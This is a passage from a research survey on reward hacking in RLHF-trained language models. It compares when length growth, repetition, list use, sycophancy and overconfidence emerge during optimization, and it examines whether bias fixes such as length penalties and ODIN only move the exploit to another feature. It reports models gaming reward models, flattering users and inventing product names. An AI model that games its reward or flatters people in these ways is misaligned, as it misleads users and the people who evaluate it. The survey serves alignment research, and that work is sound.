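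Garbled text in stories may be fairly common. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) prints a story from a policy trained on rubric scores in which a string of symbols interrupts an ordinary sentence. That policy's repetition score was only slightly higher than its starting model's (13.6 compared with 11.5). A few bad tokens in a 2,000-word story may hardly affect its score, which would let them spread while the rest stays fluent. The same tokens would be more noticeable in a short factual answer.

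### When length and repetition arrive together

Rewarding length directly can make repetition appear at the start of training. In *Chart-RVR* (2025), the policy answered questions about charts, and part of its reward depended on writing enough reasoning. It sometimes added line breaks or other filler to reach the required length, usually early in training, and this could cause a permanent collapse. Repetition is an easy way to add tokens, so a reward for length also rewards repetition unless something else penalizes it.

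Wang and colleagues describe a better-disguised version in reasoning models, called *stalling tokens*, which look like deep thinking but only protect the score.

In Verma's notes on small training runs, repetition also appears early. The loops described earlier start at about step 50, while length bias usually develops over steps 100 to 200. These are typical figures from different runs with program-checked rewards, so they don't establish a reverse order, but they don't support the claimed order either.

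### What changes with the algorithm

*When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) compares PPO, DPO and a version of PPO that subtracts the reward model's uncertainty from the reward. The policies are small, about the size of GPT-2, and answer 64 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. For each prompt, Abahana compares the answers at two neighboring checkpoints and records whether the reward model's score and a Claude judge's score each went up or down.

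| Class | Reward model's score | Judge's score | All 1,920 comparisons | PPO without a KL penalty (256) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable alignment | Up | Up | 100 | 26 |
| Reward hacking | Up | Down | 127 | 37 |
| Optimization collapse | Down | Down | 99 | 27 |
| Proxy under-alignment | Down | Up | 122 | 30 |
| Conservative stagnation | Same | Same | 748 | 10 |
| Mixed | Only one of the two changed | Only one of the two changed | 724 | 126 |

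A separate label, *evaluator gaming*, marks the 75 comparisons in which the Claude judge and an OpenAI judge moved in opposite directions.

Reward hacking made up 14.5% of comparisons for PPO without a KL penalty. Subtracting uncertainty lowered this to 11.3% or 10.9%, depending on the weight, but the confidence intervals for the reduction include zero. DPO had no reward hacking.

These differences are less informative than they look. In the run without a KL penalty, both scores changed in 120 comparisons, and 37 of those counted as reward hacking. That is not far from the 30 or so expected if each score had been equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the other.

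Most of the answers were probably identical, which would explain the DPO result more simply than resistance to hacking does. In 418 of the 512 comparisons for DPO and the fine-tuned reference models, neither score changed by more than a hundred-millionth of a point, and a reward model would hardly ever give two different answers scores that close.

Reward hacking also didn't increase steadily with optimization strength. Its share was 9.4% at β = 0.03, 0.8% at both 0.01 and 0.005, 7.4% at 0.001 and 14.5% with no penalty. The runs differ in other ways, including how they sampled answers, so the low values in the middle may not be due to β.

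Abahana recorded repetition and word variety in every answer but used them only to predict which answers would be hacked by the next checkpoint. The prediction ranked an answer that was about to be hacked above one that wasn't 82% of the time. Longer answers with more varied words were at higher risk, and repetitive ones at slightly lower risk, though Abahana warns against reading these as causes. The paper gives no repetition rates over training.

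Length is another counterexample, since hacked answers became 3.9 words shorter on average between checkpoints and the others became 2.7 words shorter. In one hacked answer about tax software, the policy replaced real product names with "UberTax" and "LyftTax". The reward model's score rose, while one judge's score fell from 6 to 2 and the other's from 7 to 4. The text is readable but the products are made up, which fits none of the six behaviors.

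### Twenty studies side by side

*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO against a Skywork reward model, then compared length, bullet lists, self-praise and "engagement bait" before and after training. Answers grew by almost 170 words, and engagement bait became more common. This comparison can't show which change came first, but measuring the same four features at ten checkpoints during training would have directly tested much of the claimed order.

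The table covers the main experiments in which researchers optimized a model's outputs and looked at what it wrote. "Learned" means a reward model fitted to preferences.

| Study | Task | Reward source | Optimizer | Range of optimization | Behaviors measured | Earliest change | Latest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Reddit summaries | Learned | PPO | 3.8 to 250 nats | Length, broken text | Length, by 18 nats | One template, 250 nats |
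| Gao and colleagues | Instructions | Learned from a gold model | Best-of-n, PPO | Best-of-n to about 10 nats | None of the six | Not measured | Not measured |
| Singhal and colleagues | Questions, chat | Learned | PPO | Several KL coefficients | Length | Length | Not measured |
| Shen and colleagues | Chat, summaries | Learned | PPO | Full run | Length | Length | Not measured |
| Li and colleagues | Chat | Learned | GRPO | 400 steps | Length | Length | Not measured |
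| Rafailov and colleagues | Reddit summaries | Preference pairs | DPO | Seven KL coefficients | Length | Length, at low KL | Unidentified exploit |
| Zhang, Xiong and colleagues | Chat | Learned, with planted bias | Best-of-n, DPO, PPO | Three rounds of DPO | Lists, bold text | Both, by round one | Both still rising |
| Wang, Zeng and colleagues | Chat | Learned | Reinforcement learning | About 100 or 430 steps | Length, headings, bold text, lists | Start and end only | Start and end only |
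| Sharma and colleagues | Chat | Learned | Best-of-n, reinforcement learning | Best-of-n to 7.3 nats, one full run | Sycophancy | Present at the start | Not measured |
| Shapira and colleagues | Factual questions | Learned | Best-of-n, PPO | Several values of n | Sycophancy | Up or down, by prompt | Not measured |
| Cohen and colleagues | Simulated teaching | Sentiment classifier | PPO | 10 and 20 nats | Silence | Not measured | Silence |
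| Lyu and colleagues | Math | Language-model judge | GRPO | At least 300 steps | Planted patterns | Most exposed pattern | Most accepted pattern |
| *Pressure, What Pressure?* | Reducing sycophancy | Reward against sycophancy | GRPO | Full run | Length | Length fell | Shortest allowed answers |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | Dialogue, summaries | Learned, or a classifier | PPO | 20,000 steps | Lists or length, by task | Not dated | Not dated |
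| Rubric study | Health, instructions | Judge with planted bias | GRPO | Up to at least 631 steps | One planted feature per run | Polite closing, step 68 | Self-praise, step 478 |
| Abahana | Dialogue | Learned | PPO, DPO | Up to 1,200 steps | Length, repetition | Not dated | Not dated |
| Baldo and colleagues | Counseling, stories | Learned | GRPO variant | 200 steps | Any habit a language model flagged | Validation, step 5, or garbled text, step 15 | Lists, step 187, or formatting, step 175 |
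| *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* | Chat | Learned | GRPO | One trained model | Length, lists, self-praise, engagement bait | Start and end only | Start and end only |
| *Chart-RVR* | Chart questions | Includes a length reward | Reinforcement learning | Early training | Length, repetition | Both together | Collapse |
| *Rubric Curriculum RL* | Stories | Rubric scores | Reinforcement learning | One trained model | Repetition, stray symbols | Start and end only | Start and end only |

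Six of the 20 rows record more than one of the six behaviors in the same run. Three of these rows compare only the start of training with one later point. Abahana doesn't say when each behavior appeared, and *Chart-RVR* describes length and repetition as a single early failure. Only the remaining row, from Baldo and colleagues, can be used to test the order, and penalties were changing the reward during that run.

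The row for Stiennon and colleagues combines policies trained against different reward models, so it doesn't show a sequence under a single reward model. Lyu and colleagues observe an order within runs, but mostly for patterns other than the six behaviors.

Comparing only the start and end of training can give a badly wrong estimate of when a behavior began. In the rubric study, researchers gave training logs to language-model agents and asked when hacking had begun. One agent examined little besides the first and last checkpoints and answered step 631, the last one, but hacking had begun at step 116.

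The values in the range column can't be put on one scale either, because the spread of scores differs between reward models. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, half a standard deviation of the reward was 6.81 points, so the standard deviation was about 13.6. By the approximation K ≈ η² · Var(r)/2, η = 1 with that reward model gives the same K as η = 13.6 with one whose scores have a standard deviation of 1.

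### What laboratories publish

Separate groups have reproduced length growth more convincingly than any other finding. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3 models against a Skywork reward model, and *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* trained a Llama model against one. Answers became much longer in both studies. But the rewards came from the same developer, so the agreement may reflect what Skywork's reward models favor as much as a general rule.

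Large developers have published some observations of model behavior during training, usually in research papers. OpenAI published broken summaries from a 2020 policy, Anthropic plotted sycophancy over the run that produced Claude 2, and Google plotted list use and response length for small models. Each tracked different behavior, so their results can't confirm or contradict one another about the order.

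System cards, the documents that developers release alongside a model, mainly describe the finished model. No known system card plots several of the six behaviors over a training run. Incident statements, such as OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, explain a difference between two releases, so they don't show when in a training run a behavior appeared.

Outside researchers often can't fill the gap by repeating a developer's run. The counseling experiment in Baldo and colleagues, in which validation came first, used private patient conversations and a proprietary reward model, so others can rerun only the story experiment.

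## What happens to the order when the first exploit is blocked?

Developers usually limit how long answers can grow. Reward model biases often surface only after training, and Lamparth and colleagues note that developers then tend to fix them one at a time. They argue that fixing one bias can shift optimization to features correlated with it, which they call *reward bias substitution*. A run with length control can therefore show a different sequence of behaviors from a run without it, even with the same base policy and preference data.

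### Removing one reward changes how fast the others grow

Under the covariance rule, a feature's growth depends on its own reward and on the rewards for features correlated with it. In an invented example, a base policy's answers vary in length, use of lists and how certain they sound. Longer answers contain more lists (correlation 0.4) and sound less certain (correlation −0.4), because qualifications take up words. Lists and certainty are uncorrelated. The reward model adds 0.3 points per standard deviation of each. The table shows how many standard deviations each feature gains per unit of η under three rewards for length.

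| Feature | Length earns +1 | Length earns 0 | Length earns −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Lists | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Certainty | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

In the first column, answers get longer first, then use more lists, while slowly becoming less certain. In the second, lists and certainty increase together. In the third, certainty increases first and the use of lists barely grows.

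"Substitution" is a slightly misleading word for this, because the reward for certainty is 0.3 in every column. In the first column, certain answers lost more reward by being short than they gained by being certain, and without the length reward that disadvantage disappeared. Removing the length reward also slows features that correlate with length, such as lists, and speeds up features that correlate with brevity. Baldo and colleagues' retrained reward model may be a real case of the third column, since it led to counseling replies as short as "Night."

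Whether length control delays lists also depends on whether the runs are compared at equal η or at equal KL divergence. If the features are normally distributed, the KL divergence at η = 1 is half the variance of the reward, which is 0.59 nats in the first column and 0.09 in the second. The run without a length reward needs η ≈ 2.6 to reach 0.59 nats. At equal η, lists grow less than half as fast without the length reward. At an equal 0.59 nats, they grow slightly more without it, by 0.77 standard deviations compared with 0.70.

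### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

Lamparth and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, with GRPO for 600 steps on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The reward was the score from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B minus λ points for every 100 tokens. They used λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
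|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended trivia) | 56% | 41% |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | No change | No change |

The third row is the chance that a random right answer has higher stated confidence than a random wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones.

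Without the length penalty, stated confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the level of the untrained model. The penalty therefore caused the shift, and only the length-controlled runs became overconfident. This fits the invented table, where certainty grows only after longer answers stop earning more reward. It also fits the earlier evidence that reward models give lower scores to expressions of uncertainty. A length penalty adds to the incentive to drop them, because they make answers longer.

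However, confidence rose by 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so the main problem may be that the model became less accurate and its confidence didn't fall to match. Brevity probably caused some of the accuracy loss directly. A small model that no longer writes out what it knows before answering could get more open-ended questions wrong, while a multiple-choice question needs only a letter. If so, the penalty removed something useful along with the padding, and the policy didn't need a new exploit to get worse.

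The penalty was also a second correction, since Lamparth and colleagues report that Skywork's developers had already curated their preference data to reduce length bias. The experiment covers one small model, one reward model and one form of penalty, so it shows that substitution can happen but not how often.

### Agreement takes fewer words

Whether a length penalty encourages sycophancy depends on whether sycophantic answers are longer or shorter than honest ones. Lamparth and colleagues measured this with posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were wrong in a dispute. They used posts where other users had judged the author to be at fault, collected 14,375 open-ended responses from eight models, and had a language model label whether each response endorsed the author.

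Endorsing responses were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for the model and the prompt (95% confidence interval 108.9 to 140.0). When the researchers asked separately for a yes-or-no verdict, the verdict had no reliable association with length (15 characters shorter, with an interval from 30.3 shorter to 0.3 longer).

On prompts like these, endorsing responses are shorter, the opposite of the invented correlation of 0.3 between flattery and length used earlier, so a length penalty speeds up endorsement. The difference of 124.5 characters is roughly 31 tokens at about four characters per token. A penalty of 8 points per 100 tokens would therefore favor the endorsing response by about 2.5 points, which by the preference formula corresponds to labelers choosing it 92% of the time. If flattery does appear late in ordinary runs, the length reward could be part of the reason,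 and blocking the length exploit could make flattery appear earlier.

The GRPO experiment doesn't confirm this, since sycophancy, measured by how often answers flipped, did not change significantly as λ increased. The two results are compatible because changing an answer and endorsing someone's conduct are different forms of sycophancy, but nobody seems to have tested whether a length penalty increases endorsement. The survey measured finished models without optimizing them, so it shows only that the necessary correlation exists.

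### Why a fixed test can't tell removal from relocation

Researchers often check a fix by scoring the same set of answers with the reward model before and after it. Suppose the answers vary independently in length, certainty and true quality, each with a standard deviation of 1. The old reward model adds up all three, and the new one adds up only certainty and quality. The reward's correlation with length falls from 0.58 to 0, and its correlation with true quality rises from 0.58 to 0.71, so the fix appears to work on this test.

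The table covers training from four base policies at η = 1, with the old and the fixed reward model. It shows how far certainty and quality end up above the base policy, in standard deviations.

| Base policy | Length–certainty correlation | Length–quality correlation | Certainty, old → fixed | Quality, old → fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0.5 → 1.0 | Success |
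| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 → 1.0 | 0.5 → 1.0 | Better answers, more overconfidence |
| C | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 → 1.0 | 1.5 → 1.0 | Substitution |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.5 → 1.0 | Overcorrection |

Average length falls by one standard deviation in every row. The test results are also the same in every row, because the rows share the same reward models and test answers and differ only in the base policy. This is a version of the construction Lamparth and colleagues use to prove that no score computed from a fixed test distribution can separate these four outcomes, even if the test includes the true quality of every answer. They also prove that measuring the optimized policies' outputs is enough to separate the outcomes if the researcher knows which features to track.

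The paper's own version uses a positive correlation between the two biases, so the second one falls when length is no longer rewarded. The paper counts a change in either direction as substitution, so a fix that reduced two biases at once and left quality the same would qualify, which seems too harsh.

The proof relies on the test answers not coming from the base policy. If the base policy did generate them, a researcher can weight each answer by exp(η · r) to estimate what the optimized policy would do. That estimate becomes unreliable when the optimized policy concentrates on answers the base policy rarely gives, as it would in the later stages of the claimed order.

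Tests that only check which of two answers scores higher also don't detect changes in the scale of the scores. Doubling every score keeps the rankings the same but affects training the same way as doubling η. A fix usually changes the spread of the scores, so it can leave the policy better or worse optimized without changing the test result.

Huang and colleagues' (2025) calibration estimates how a reward model's scores depend on length and removes that part. When Lamparth and colleagues applied it to five reward models, the average absolute correlation between length and reward on AlpacaEval fell from 0.316 to 0.037. That figure pools answers to different prompts, but a policy is rewarded for beating other answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four strongest reward models favored shorter answers after the calibration, and for three of them this preference was stronger than their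 original length preference in either direction. On school math problems, the same four favored longer answers more than they had before.

Best-of-n selection then lowered the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval below its starting value in two cases and raised it in two others. Accuracy on the math problems dropped by 3.6 points in one case.

### What earlier fixes measured

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), one of the better-known early fixes, changes the reward model instead of adding a penalty. It gives the reward model two outputs that share the same internal representation and trains their sum to predict human choices. Further training terms push one output to track length and the other to be uncorrelated with it. *ODIN* then discards the length output and trains the policy on the other, which should reflect content.

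They fitted both this model and an ordinary one to 22,065 comparisons from the OpenAssistant dataset. The rank correlation between length and reward fell from 0.42 with the ordinary model to 0.01 with this one, while accuracy on held-out comparisons fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

The reward model still tended to favor longer answers. It agreed with people 82.4% of the time when they preferred the longer answer and 45.4% of the time when they preferred the shorter one. People preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs, so the reward model must have picked the longer one in about 73% of them, compared with about 78% for the ordinary reward model. Evidently, a reward model's scores can have almost no correlation with length across all answers while the model still clearly tends to favor the longer answer in direct comparisons.

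Chen and colleagues also measured answer quality by having GPT-4 compare the trained policies' answers with those of the starting model, Vicuna-7B. They plotted the results against average length so that a policy could not win just by writing more. At 210 tokens and above, the policies trained with the new reward model did better than the others. Eight college students also preferred their answers to those of policies that wrote at similar length but were trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty.

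For policies whose responses averaged 230 tokens, TruthfulQA accuracy was 34.6% with the new reward model and 33.9% with the ordinary one, up from 32.7% before training. Scores on the other three capability benchmarks, MMLU, BBH (a set of difficult reasoning tasks) and DROP (reading comprehension), changed by less than half a point.

These checks would probably have missed the failure in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, stayed flat there while open-ended accuracy collapsed, and the TruthfulQA score also comes from multiple-choice questions. Chen and colleagues did not measure stated confidence or sycophancy in their main experiments, and they left other kinds of reward hacking to future work.

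This gap is common. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing reward model biases and sorted them by the evidence they offer:

- In five, quality fell in at least one setting, although for two of these the drop appeared only in Lamparth and colleagues' own tests.
- Twelve others report better quality after optimization but don't report what happened to a full set of other features.
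- The remaining 13 don't measure the quality of optimized outputs at all.

None of the reviewed works provides enough evidence to certify that it removed a bias without moving it elsewhere, and none measures the confidence of the optimized policy. The fixes may still have worked, since the standard of evidence is strict and most of the works were published before it. But a published curve of falling length doesn't show which behavior, if any, replaced the excess length.

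### Fixes that report gains

Some fixes do seem to improve quality. Of the methods Lamparth and colleagues re-tested, one from Fein and colleagues still improved quality with four of the five reward models. GR³, from Li and colleagues, kept chat answers short without scoring worse than plain GRPO.

GR³ multiplies the reward by a length factor because a policy can exploit a subtracted penalty with short, useless answers. Li and colleagues found that a subtracted penalty lowered the task reward at every strength they tried, while the multiplied one did not. Lamparth and colleagues used a subtracted penalty, so some of the damage in their experiment could come from the form of the penalty. Comparing confidence and TriviaQA accuracy under both forms, with the same model and reward model, would test this.

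The math results in the same paper show that the damage can go unnoticed on a single benchmark. An earlier method by Arora and Zanette subtracts a length penalty only from correct answers. After 800 steps, it scored 41.3 on competition problems from AIME 2024, about the same as plain GRPO's 41.0, but on the easier MATH500 problems it scored 60.5 to GRPO's 87.2. GR³ scored 44.0 and 88.7 while using 32% and 58% fewer tokens than GRPO. Anyone who had looked only at AIME would have thought that both methods worked. The rewards came from checking answers, not from a learned reward model, so this is only an analogy for RLHF.

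Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a fix by optimizing the same base policy against the reward model before and after the fix, then comparing what the two resulting policies write. The comparison should cover correctness and at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and it should include two base policies from different model families. They also recommend reporting the spread of the reward model's scores, since a change in scale can look like a change in behavior.

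If quality falls, applying only part of the correction helps identify the cause. If any partial correction improves quality, the full one was too strong; otherwise, the feature probably carried real information about quality.

Judging whether a feature changed requires a noise threshold, because no feature will stay exactly the same between two runs. Tracking more features produces more false alarms. With three independent features and a 5% false-positive rate for each, at least one will appear to have changed about 14% of the time even if the fix affected none of them. Finding no change in the measured features doesn't rule out changes in others.

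A study of the order would also have to include lists and repetition in the comparison. Best-of-n takes the least compute to start with, but n = 64 reaches only about 3.2 nats of KL divergence. A fix that delays an exploit past that point would look the same as one that removes it, so the study should also train at least one pair of policies until quality falls.
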